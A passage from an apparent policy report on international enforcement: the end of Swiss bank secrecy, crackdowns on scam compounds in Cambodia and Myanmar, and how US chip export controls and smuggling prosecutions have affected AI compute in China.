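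Congress meanwhile extended the threat to banks worldwide with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010. Under the act, a foreign bank must report its American customers' accounts or lose 30% of certain payments it receives from the United States. Banks everywhere hold American securities, so few could refuse. Many needed a change in their own country's law before they could send the data, and more than 100 governments signed agreements to allow it. About 80 Swiss banks also avoided prosecution by describing what they had done and paying a total of $1.36 billion.

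Some bankers kept helping Americans hide money. Credit Suisse pleaded guilty in 2014 and paid $2.6 billion, but in 2025 one of its subsidiaries pleaded guilty, admitted that it had continued the practice, and paid another $511 million.

### Where the hidden money went

The United States was pursuing its own taxpayers. Other countries had less power over Swiss banks, and at first they settled for weaker promises. In April 2009 the G20 threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to share bank information on request. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year. But a tax authority could use a treaty only if it already suspected a particular person, and a haven could sign its treaties with countries whose citizens kept little money in it.

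*The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014), by Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman, measures the effect of treaties between havens and depositors' home countries, using confidential figures on bank deposits broken down by the owner's country and the bank's country. It compares, for example, French deposits in a haven that had signed a treaty with France with French deposits in one that had not. A treaty reduced the deposits it covered by about 11%. The money mostly went to havens that had no treaty with the depositor's country, and little came home. The havens held about $2.7 trillion in total in 2011, the same as in 2007. The havens that complied least gained clients from those that complied most.

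FATCA changed what other governments thought they could ask for. In 2014 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a common standard under which banks report foreigners' accounts to their own government every year without waiting for a request, and that government passes the data to each customer's home country. The first countries exchanged data in 2017, and Switzerland joined in 2018. More than 100 jurisdictions now take part.

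The *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024*, from the EU Tax Observatory in Paris, estimates that households hold wealth worth about 10% of world GDP offshore, much the same share as a decade earlier. But its central estimate is that owners now hide only about a quarter of this wealth from the tax authorities, down from nearly all of it in 2013, so the total alone doesn't show the policy's effect. The estimate of a quarter is rough because it depends on assumptions about how well banks report, but the fall is too large to be only an artefact.

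People kept moving hidden money beyond the reach of the rules, but on a smaller scale. The United States receives data under FATCA but never joined the Common Reporting Standard. Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage (2020) found that the standard cut foreigners' deposits in havens by roughly a tenth and that deposits in the United States grew. Other owners bought property, which the standard doesn't cover. The United States is now one of the better places for a foreigner to hide money, and no other state is strong enough to force it to give up secrecy the way it forced Switzerland.

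### The Prince Group and Cambodia

Scam compounds are guarded sites where workers, many of them trafficked and held by force, defraud people online. They grew quickly in Cambodia and Myanmar around 2020. FATF put Cambodia on its grey list in 2019 and removed it in 2023, while the industry was booming.

Cambodian leaders had good reasons to leave the scam compounds alone. Annual scam revenue may have reached $19 billion, or nearly 40% of GDP, according to an estimate quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *How Cybercrime Became a Leading Industry in ‘Scambodia’*. Much of that money must have left the country, so the figure overstates Cambodia's gain, but powerful people profited. Two Cambodian senators are among the alleged bosses sanctioned by the United States or wanted by other countries. Chen Zhi, chairman of the Prince Group conglomerate, gave the government more than $18 million and became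 an adviser, with the rank of minister, to the then prime minister, according to Asia Sentinel's *Under Pressure, Cambodia Cleans Out Cyberscam Compounds*.

In October 2025 the United States and Britain sanctioned the Prince Group, and American prosecutors unsealed an indictment against Chen (Wong, 2025, *Cambodia's Prince Group Sanctioned By US and UK Over Global Fraud*). They charged him with conspiring to commit wire fraud and money laundering, and alleged that he ran compounds staffed by forced labour. They also took about $15 billion in bitcoin that they linked to him, without needing Cambodia's help. The group called the accusations baseless, and no court has yet tried him on the American charges.

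Singapore, Hong Kong and Taiwan soon followed, freezing hundreds of millions of dollars in assets. South Korea imposed sanctions on 15 people and 132 entities in November, according to KBS World's *Alleged Scam Kingpin Arrested in Cambodia, Deported to China*. Cambodia was defensive at first, but it revoked Chen's citizenship in December, arrested him on 6 January 2026 and then sent him to China. It also put the bank he had founded into liquidation.

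China set up a task force on the Prince Group in 2020, according to The Business Times' *Cambodia to keep up crackdown on scam centres*. Cambodia's foreign minister said that full cooperation with Beijing began months before Chen's arrest. But the task force had existed for five years by then, and Cambodia acted within three months of the American and British sanctions. The sanctions probably gave Cambodia more to lose than to gain by protecting Chen. Sending him to China satisfied Cambodia's most important ally and kept him out of an American court, where he might have testified about Cambodian officials.

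By October 2026, Cambodian courts had frozen more than $300 million in bank accounts and property worth nearly $1 billion, and issued 32 arrest warrants, according to The Straits Times' *Anti-scam action sees US$1b in Cambodia's Prince Group assets frozen* (2026). The government may eventually keep the property, which gives it a reason to pursue a fallen tycoon but not a sitting senator. The Star's *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* (2026) reports hardly any arrests among the powerful people the United States has linked to the scams.

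### Whether the Cambodian compounds closed

Cambodia began a national crackdown in July 2025, before the sanctions on Chen. It says that by the end of September 2026 it had investigated 910 sites (including 86 major scam centres), detained and charged 5,778 people, and sent home 22,892 foreigners.

Outsiders can't verify much of this. An official said in September that Cambodia had eradicated its large compounds, but the government had not published a full list of the places it raided, according to CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026). Asia Sentinel cites reports that many people left some compounds before the police came, apparently after a tip-off. The Wall Street Journal found that many large operations had scattered, making them harder to track.

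Cambodia has also emptied these places before. In 2019 it banned online gambling, apparently under Chinese pressure, and an estimated 450,000 Chinese people had left by 2020. Scammers soon moved into the empty buildings. In the present campaign, the government has gone further by arresting a major boss and freezing his property. Whether the industry has gone will be clear only after a few years without raids.

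### Myanmar, where the government was not in charge

China pushed harder in Myanmar. In 2023 a few families allied with Myanmar's army controlled the scam industry near the Chinese border. China demanded action for months and issued warrants for family leaders. It also did little to restrain the rebels who attacked the area that October and promised to end the scams. By the end of the year, China had received about 41,000 suspects from Myanmar. In January 2026 it executed 11 people from one family's organisation.

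The scam business carried on farther south, along Myanmar's border with Thailand, where militias protect the compounds and take a share of the profits. In February 2025 Thailand cut off electricity, fuel and internet to several border towns. The militias released about 7,000 workers, but operators brought in diesel generators and Starlink satellite terminals, and builders were soon putting up new blocks. In October 2025 Myanmar's army raided KK Park, the best-known compound, and SpaceX disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals. A year later, FATF still described extensive fraud coming from Myanmar. It said it would consider countermeasures if it saw no further progress by February 2027, though these would punish a government that doesn't control much of the area where the scammers work.

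Compounds now operate in Africa, Europe and Central America as well as Asia, according to a FATF report approved in October 2026. Some may be new businesses that copied the method, but the UN Office on Drugs and Crime warned in 2025 that Asian syndicates were expanding abroad as pressure grew at home. Reported losses don't reliably show whether total losses have fallen, because about 70% of victims don't report them, according to FATF's president.

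### What made the difference

| | Money-laundering lists | Swiss bank secrecy | Cambodian compounds | Compounds in Myanmar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the host feared losing | Cheap access to foreign banks | Its largest bank, and its banks' access to dollars | Trade, tourism and good relations with China and the United States | Little, for the militias that protect the sites |
| Who applied pressure | About 40 FATF members, mostly through private banks | The United States first, then the G20 and over 100 jurisdictions | The United States, Britain, China, South Korea and others | China, Thailand and the United States |
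| What outsiders could check | The text of laws; enforcement only in part | Account data, which tax authorities could match with tax returns | Arrests and deportations, but not the number of working sites | Satellite images of buildings; little of what happens inside |
| Result | New laws, often weakly enforced | Much less hidden money, with some displacement | Many raids, one major boss arrested, many operations scattered | Closures near China, continued scamming near Thailand |

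One powerful state was enough to change a host's policy. The United States made UBS disclose client accounts largely on its own, and China got its suspects out of northern Myanmar with little help. Stopping the business from moving elsewhere took far more countries. The G20's treaties failed because they left some havens uncovered, and automatic exchange of account information did better because most havens joined at about the same time.

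The hosts also gave up things they could do without. Switzerland kept a large banking industry after it gave up secrecy, and Cambodia handed over a Chinese-born tycoon while mostly leaving its own senators alone. Neither government believed that its survival depended on the business. A state would be in a similar position if it hosted a foreign company's AI training for the rent, but not if it wanted the model for its own defence. Malaysia and Singapore would find it hard to resist joint American and Chinese pressure because they depend heavily on foreign trade.

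A large data centre can't be moved as quickly as bank deposits or a scam operation, because it needs a building and a great deal of power. Its customer can move much faster, by copying a half-trained model to rented chips in another country. The host state could then show inspectors an idle data centre and truthfully say that the training there had stopped.

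## Have chip export controls held back AI training in China?

American export controls have probably slowed AI training in China by limiting how much computing power Chinese companies can get, but those companies still train large models. China has received about a tenth of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, enough for many training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly half a year.

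The export controls on China are the closest real test of denying compute to a country that wants it. They are a poor test of enforcing a training rule and provide almost no evidence about deterrence, because the United States wants to keep a rival's AI weaker than its own, and China could not get the controls lifted by promising to train smaller models. The controls can also succeed just by slowing China down, since every month of delay helps a country that wants to stay ahead, while a treaty that caps training fails the first time someone exceeds the cap.

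### Why anyone can control the supply

An AI chip has two main parts. The logic die, a piece of silicon of up to about 850 square millimetres, does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it must supply data fast enough to keep it from idling.

Nvidia supplies more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, with Google and Amazon next, according to BestHub's *2026 AI Index*, a summary of a Stanford report. All three rely on TSMC's factories to make their chips, on ASML's machines, and on memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, so a customer refused at any of these steps has almost no other supplier.

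Most of these suppliers are outside the United States, but the foreign direct product rule applies American export law to them. It covers an item made abroad if its maker used certain American technology or software, or made it in a plant that depends on American equipment, as TSMC's plants do. If TSMC made a restricted chip for a Chinese customer without a licence, it would break American law even if neither the chip nor the buyer ever entered the United States, and it could lose access to the equipment and software it needs to stay in business.

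The Dutch government also restricts what ASML can sell. Heffernan reports in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that ASML does not ship China its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits. It still sells some older machines there and expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026.

The foreign direct product rule depends on manufacturers knowing who their customers are. In 2020, the United States barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips. But according to Epoch AI, a teardown of Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025 found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI says Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both.

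### How the limits changed

BIS sets its limits mainly in TPP, which is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832.

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted chips that had both a total processing performance of at least 4,800 and a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which matched the H100's arithmetic speed but had a slower connection. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, added a measure of computing power per area of silicon, and extended the controls to more countries and to foreign branches of Chinese companies. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below the new limits.

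The Biden administration announced a worldwide licence requirement in January 2025. That May, days before the requirement was due to take effect, the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* links the resulting gap in controls to the growth of data centres in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent computing power.

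The Trump administration also reversed its policy on direct sales. It blocked Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, then agreed to allow it if Nvidia handed over 15% of the revenue. But Nvidia reportedly stopped making the H20 after the Chinese government banned it on security grounds (Observer, *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates, But China Tensions Cloud Its A.I. Chip*, 2025). Some analysts thought China was holding out for something better (Hindustan Times, *U.S. Plans to Approve Export of Nvidia’s H200 Chip to China*).

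If so, it worked. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed and more memory. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, rates it almost six times as powerful as the H20. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that BIS published in January 2026:

- Sales to China must not reduce the supply for American customers, or exceed half the quantity shipped to them.
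- Chinese buyers must have procedures for complying with export rules, including screening of their own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. They incur a 25% tariff on the way in.

Suppliers and buyers would have learned from these changes that the limits were negotiable. That matters little for denying access to chips while a limit is in force, but it would matter a lot if governments wanted to use the same controls as a threat.

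### Approved, exported and delivered

On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In November the same committee released licensing data showing that BIS had approved nearly 900,000 chips by the end of May. The two statements are compatible because the licensing data counts approvals, not exports.

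| Period | What it counts | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to May 2026 | Chips that companies asked to sell to China | 3.4 million |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | Chips that BIS approved, from Nvidia, AMD and others | 879,868 |
| By 14 July 2026 | H200s shipped to mainland China or Hong Kong | "Very few" |
| November 2026 | H200s in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese permission | About 600,000 |
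| November 2026 | H200s that several large internet companies had each obtained | About 10,000 each |

A BIS licence allows a sale but doesn't guarantee delivery. In May, about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s, but none had received any. Mathur (2026) notes in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that the committee's records mark the orders as "not shipped". The orders include 75,000 H200s each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

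China also had to approve the imports. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but that most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* puts the number of chips in Hong Kong at 600,000, citing two unnamed people. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so any licensed chips there had already cleared American export controls. Kessler's "minimal" was probably accurate in July but badly out of date by November.

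Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed chips of the H200's generation for the quarter ending 25 October, too little to include most of the 600,000 stockpiled chips. Spread over all of them, that would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet sold the chips to their final buyers, or the count is too high. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these products to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

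If the count is right, the 600,000 H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong could complete two training runs the size of Grok 4's in 90 days at the speed Apertus achieved per chip. In the second half of 2026, then, China's own import policy did more than American licensing to keep H200s out of Chinese data centres.

### How much computing power China has

Analysts compare chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, usually by dividing each chip's arithmetic speed by that of an H100. Their totals for China still differ widely, mostly because they include different things.

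Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips that Chinese companies bought legally, including Huawei chips, but not smuggled or rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises later work that uses customs records to estimate where chips ended up. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds chips that Chinese companies use remotely, and describes its estimate as reliable only to within a factor of ten. The Institute for Progress also counts remote use, according to the Russian news site ServerNews.

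| Estimate | Period | What it counts | China's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by owner | End of 2025 | Legal purchases, including Huawei chips | Just over 5% of the world total |
| Epoch AI, by location | Since 2022 | Imports and Chinese-made chips | About 10% of the world total |
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | Chips in China, including smuggled ones, and chips used remotely | 2.8 million H100-equivalents |
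| Institute for Progress | Late 2026 | The same categories | 4.6 million H100-equivalents |

None of these totals is low enough to prevent a large training run. At Apertus's speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, and even the lower of the two absolute estimates is more than 40 times that number of chips. Chinese companies could not pool all those chips, which are spread among competitors and often in use serving users. But Alibaba's approved order of H200s would have been enough for such a run on its own.

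The controls seem to have reduced China's share. In November 2023 Nvidia said that China and other restricted destinations had recently brought in 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If Chinese buyers had kept even a fifth of the world's supply, they would now have about twice the share that Epoch AI estimates. This comparison somewhat overstates the controls' effect, because some Chinese companies were stockpiling in 2023. Still, the gap between the American and Chinese shares has kept widening. The American share of new computing power was 60–63% each year from 2022 to 2024 and rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, which draws on Epoch AI's data.

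American companies also spend more than Chinese ones. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, quotes a Goldman Sachs projection that the five largest American cloud companies would invest $764 billion in 2026, against $102 billion for China's major players. Spending more than seven times as much would give the American companies a large lead in computing power even without export controls.

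Prices are better evidence that the controls limit supply. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA. China's import limits explain part of that increase, but not the price of servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States still bans from China. Those servers cost more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million). Epoch AI puts the price of a top Blackwell chip at roughly $40,000, so eight of them would cost about $320,000 elsewhere, and the rest of the server accounts for only some of the difference. Chinese buyers evidently have the money for these chips but can't buy them at the normal price.

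### Why Huawei can't fill the gap

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, made about 800,000 of them in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia will make 5.9 million in 2026, and its average chip does nearly seven times as much arithmetic as Huawei's. Huawei's 2026 output will therefore equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power, or about 6% at the high end of the estimate. In six months, BIS approved roughly as much computing power for sale to China as Huawei will make in all of 2026.

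Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's chip output. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 chips will use slower, more ordinary memory, 510,000 will use foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and 240,000 will use Chinese HBM. When the stockpile runs out, Huawei's output could fall to about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 unless it finds more memory abroad. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China made in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

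SMIC, China's main contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's logic dies. It has no EUV machines, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes with older ones, which is slow and produces more faulty chips. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, and a single defect can ruin the whole die. In the simplest model, the share of working dies is e^(−D×A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area in square centimetres. Heffernan cites a CNAS estimate that 26% of SMIC's dies work, compared with 90% of TSMC's. If the 26% figure applied to the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's 2025 chip, D would be about 0.2, and 44% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work. Huawei shrank its dies to about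 400 square millimetres for 2026, probably to raise the share that work, according to Epoch AI. The new chip does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

Huawei tries to compensate by linking more chips together. One of its systems has 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's. According to TechCentral, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said such clusters can match the best foreign products and that there is "no need to worry" about American restrictions. Nvidia's Jensen Huang made a similar argument in an interview quoted in ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. He asked why China couldn't just use four or ten times as many chips when it had so much energy.

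Clustering can make up for slow chips only when there are plenty of them, and Huawei makes a quarter as many as Nvidia. The network linking Huawei's chips is slower too, with less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch AI also estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

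### What Chinese developers say

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model's knowledge was narrower than that of the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. When BIS restricted rented computing power in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

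Developers have some reason to exaggerate the shortage, since it excuses a weaker model and complaining about it may persuade the Chinese government to let in more Nvidia chips. But Ren, who plays the shortage down, sells competing chips. Companies' actions are better evidence than either side's statements, and companies keep trying to train on Nvidia hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* finds Chinese chips competitive for running finished models but not for training them.

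The Chinese government seems to agree. According to CNA, officials told companies in July that they could have limited numbers of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese processors for inference. The government is trying to reduce its dependence on American chips, so it probably would not have made that exception if it thought Huawei's chips were good enough for training.

### How far Chinese models lag

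In January 2026 Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Later in the year, an Institute for Progress analysis, summarised by Heffernan, put the gap at about 6.5 months. In March, users who compared anonymous answers on the Arena website rated the best American and Chinese models within 2.7% of each other. But a joint American and British assessment found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, was well behind recent American models at cyber tasks.

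The Institute for Progress estimates that American developers have 16 times as much training compute as Chinese developers, and that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. A rough check gives a similar figure. Each year, the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold, and better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a third. Together these are equivalent to a 12- to 15-fold increase in compute each year, so a 16-fold advantage equals 12 or 13 months of progress.

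The institute thinks Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training on the output of American models. The United States has accused Moonshot of doing this without permission, and China's embassy called the accusations unfounded. If the estimate is right, a country that can't buy the chips can still get part of the benefit of someone else's training run, as long as it can query the finished model. But a state that defied a worldwide cap might have no stronger model to copy.

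The controls don't account for all 13 months. If computing power were proportional to spending, the United States would have about 7.5 times as much as China. The controls would then account for the remaining factor of two, which corresponds to three or four months. This crude calculation probably understates the effect, since Chinese companies would spend more if they could buy what they wanted, but it suggests that the controls have delayed China by months rather than years.

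The lag also hasn't clearly grown, even though the American share of new computing power has. Distillation may be one reason. Smuggled and rented chips are another, and the usual estimates of China's share leave out some or all of them.

### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics argue that the controls gave China a reason to build a chip industry it would otherwise have neglected, and sales figures give this argument some support. Chinese companies supplied nearly 41% of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025, about 1.65 million out of 4 million, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* estimates that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025.

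But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a large state investment fund for chipmaking in 2014, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that China's policies already favoured self-reliance. Demand for AI chips also rose sharply worldwide in those two years, so Huawei's sales would have grown a good deal even without the controls.

The critics' argument applies better to the ban on finished chips than to the other controls. When the United States keeps Nvidia out of China, Huawei gets customers it could not have won in open competition. Some officials favoured selling the H200 for that reason. But the controls on lithography machines and memory limit how many chips Huawei can make. While memory limits production, extra orders mostly raise Huawei's prices and profits. Those profits may pay for new factories later, but so far the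 controls have denied China far more computing power than they have prompted it to create.

The case for greater efficiency is stronger. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, the chips with deliberately slowed connections. Its engineers rewrote low-level software to work around the slow connections, and designed the model to use only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. By the rule of thumb, training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the compute of Apertus, yet V3 was one of the strongest open models of its time. Scarcity surely encouraged this work. But DeepSeek published its methods, and American companies could apply them with many more chips, so the methods did more to reduce the compute needed for a given capability than to close the gap between China and the United States.

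That is a problem for anyone who wants to limit training by withholding chips, because the developers a future treaty would try to stop can use the same methods.

McGuire, a former American official, argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the controls should stay because Huawei is weak. Production estimates for the rest of this decade support him. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei hopes that stacking layers of logic will end its dependence on finer printing. The Lowy Institute, quoted in Hindustan Times' *How Nvidia, Huang fit into US-China AI race*, says this could let Huawei design chips by 2031 that are as dense as those TSMC plans to make in 2028.

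Memory may stop being the main limit sooner. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM, according to Heffernan. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Foreign lithography machines look much harder to replace. A Chinese company announced a machine for the far less demanding 28-nanometre process in 2023, but no chipmaker has used it yet.

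## Do prosecutions and blacklists stop chips and computing power reaching China through third countries?

Prosecutions and blacklists have stopped particular smugglers, but there is little evidence that the trade has shrunk. By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. The largest diversion alleged by prosecutors happened two months after Singapore raided 22 sites and charged three men over similar shipments.

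Until November 2026, a Chinese company could also use American chips without smuggling them, by renting them in a foreign data centre and training its model over the network. This was usually legal under American law. A new American rule now limits it, but data centres that were already renting to Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a licence, so it is too early to know whether they will comply.

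### How many chips get through

Smugglers hide their sales, so every estimate of smuggling relies on incomplete evidence. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS (2025) used sources such as press reports of individual deals. They estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If the median is right and most of the chips were H100s, they could have completed two training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. With only 10,000 chips, a single run would have taken about 18 months.

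In three American cases, prosecutors say the defendants diverted, or tried to divert, about $970 million worth of chips and servers between 2023 and 2025. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, that is about 24,000 chips, or a sixth of the CNAS median for 2024 alone. Either investigators have found only a small part of the trade or the median is too high. Nobody knows what share of smugglers get caught, so the cases don't show which.

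The CNAS estimate covers one year, so it can't show whether smuggling fell once the prosecutions began. The dates in the charges suggest that early arrests did not deter everyone. Singapore charged its three men in February 2025, and the largest diversion alleged in the American cases began that April. American police arrested two more suspects in late November and early December 2025. Another indictment alleges that a broker was helping that same December to deceive an American inspector about servers that had already gone to China. In September 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people over exports of Nvidia's B300, a newer chip than any in the American cases described here, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

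The total smuggled into China may still have fallen, since some smugglers may have quit while others carried on. Servers with banned Blackwell chips have a market price in China, so some evidently still arrive, but the price is so high that buyers must want many more than they can get. That shortage is probably due partly to enforcement and partly to growing demand for AI chips.

### The Super Micro case

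The biggest prosecution concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, a Californian company. In March 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, its co-founder and a board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. According to AP, the indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang directed a company in Southeast Asia to order $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025.

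The $2.5 billion that headlines often give as the amount smuggled is the value of everything the Southeast Asian company bought. Prosecutors allege in the indictment that servers worth at least $510 million were diverted to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. At $40,000 a chip, that would be about 13,000 chips in roughly three weeks, or 9% of the CNAS median for all of 2024. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says that the alleged conduct broke its rules and that it has cut ties with all three men.

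For anyone designing an inspection system, the prosecutors' most worrying allegation is that Sun and another broker set up thousands of dummy servers in a warehouse to satisfy a Commerce Department inspection. According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, the indictment also accuses Sun of lying to the officer who came to check. Dummy servers can fool an inspector who only counts labelled boxes, but not one who switches the machines on. A treaty that relied on counting chips would face the same problem, with the host government helping to set up the dummies.

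Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice. Liaw was released on bail after his arrest, and Chang is a fugitive. Neither has pleaded guilty, and the charges against them have not been proven.

### Lui and the smaller cases

Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, was arrested on 1 October 2026. The Department of Justice accuses him of using false paperwork to send servers worth more than $300 million to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). An FBI official said the buyer was the Chinese government. Whoever received the servers would have had at least 21 months to use them before the arrest.

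A Texas businessman surnamed Hsu and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025 as a result of an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper, according to Real America's Voice's *DOJ announces arrests, charges against two Chinese men over alleged smuggling*. Court documents say that he and others exported or tried to export H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million. More than $50 million in funding came from transfers that originated in China. Police also arrested Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, whom prosecutors accuse of working separately with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company.

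In November 2025 the Department of Justice also announced charges in Florida against four people accused of exporting Nvidia chips to China since September 2023.

| Case | What prosecutors allege | Defendants' status |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers, New York | $2.5 billion in orders, at least $510 million diverted | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw on bail; Chang a fugitive |
| Lui, California | Over $300 million, 2023–2024 | Arrested October 2026 |
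| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | At least $160 million exported or attempted, 2024–2025 | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan arrested and charged |
| Florida | Exports from September 2023 to November 2025 | Four people charged |

Sentences are far below the statutory maximum of 20 years for conspiring to break the export-control law. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China. This one case is weak evidence of what the organisers of much larger schemes will get, but a broker deciding whether to take the next order would notice a sentence that short.

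### Who can be caught, and who profits

Chip smugglers are much easier to arrest than foreign hackers. Of the seven people charged in the New York, California and Texas cases, only Chang is out of reach, whereas American and allied police had caught about 6% of the hackers in Hinck and Maurer's sample. A smuggler needs someone to buy from American suppliers, and that person often lives in the United States, while a hacker can do the whole job from Moscow or Beijing.

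That comparison may slightly overstate the prosecutors' success, because they may prefer to charge people they can catch. It also leaves out the customers. The defendants are sellers, brokers and middlemen, while the companies and officials who wanted the chips are mostly in China, where an American indictment can do little to them. As long as those customers keep paying, other people have a reason to replace the brokers who are arrested.

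Even if a Blackwell server outside China costs twice as much as the chips in it, smugglers who sell one to a Chinese buyer for about $3 million share a profit of more than $2 million. Deterrence requires p × C > G, and the export ban itself raises G, the gain from breaking it. Better enforcement also raises the profit, so the chance of arrest has to rise faster than the profit does. Enforcement still makes each chip more expensive for Chinese buyers and reduces the number they get, so the controls are better at denying them chips than at deterring smugglers.

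The US has also loosened its rules on some of the chips that defendants smuggled. Hsu admitted illegally exporting H200s, among other chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips, and BIS has since approved H200 sales to China. Smuggling is still a crime, but a smuggler might reasonably think that a chip banned today will be licensed for export later.

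American agencies say fines for export violations have grown 18-fold since the previous administration, according to UA.News' *US confirms investigation into Singapore's Megaspeed*. The increase reflects more enforcement effort or bigger cases, but it doesn't measure how many chips still reached China.

### Megaspeed

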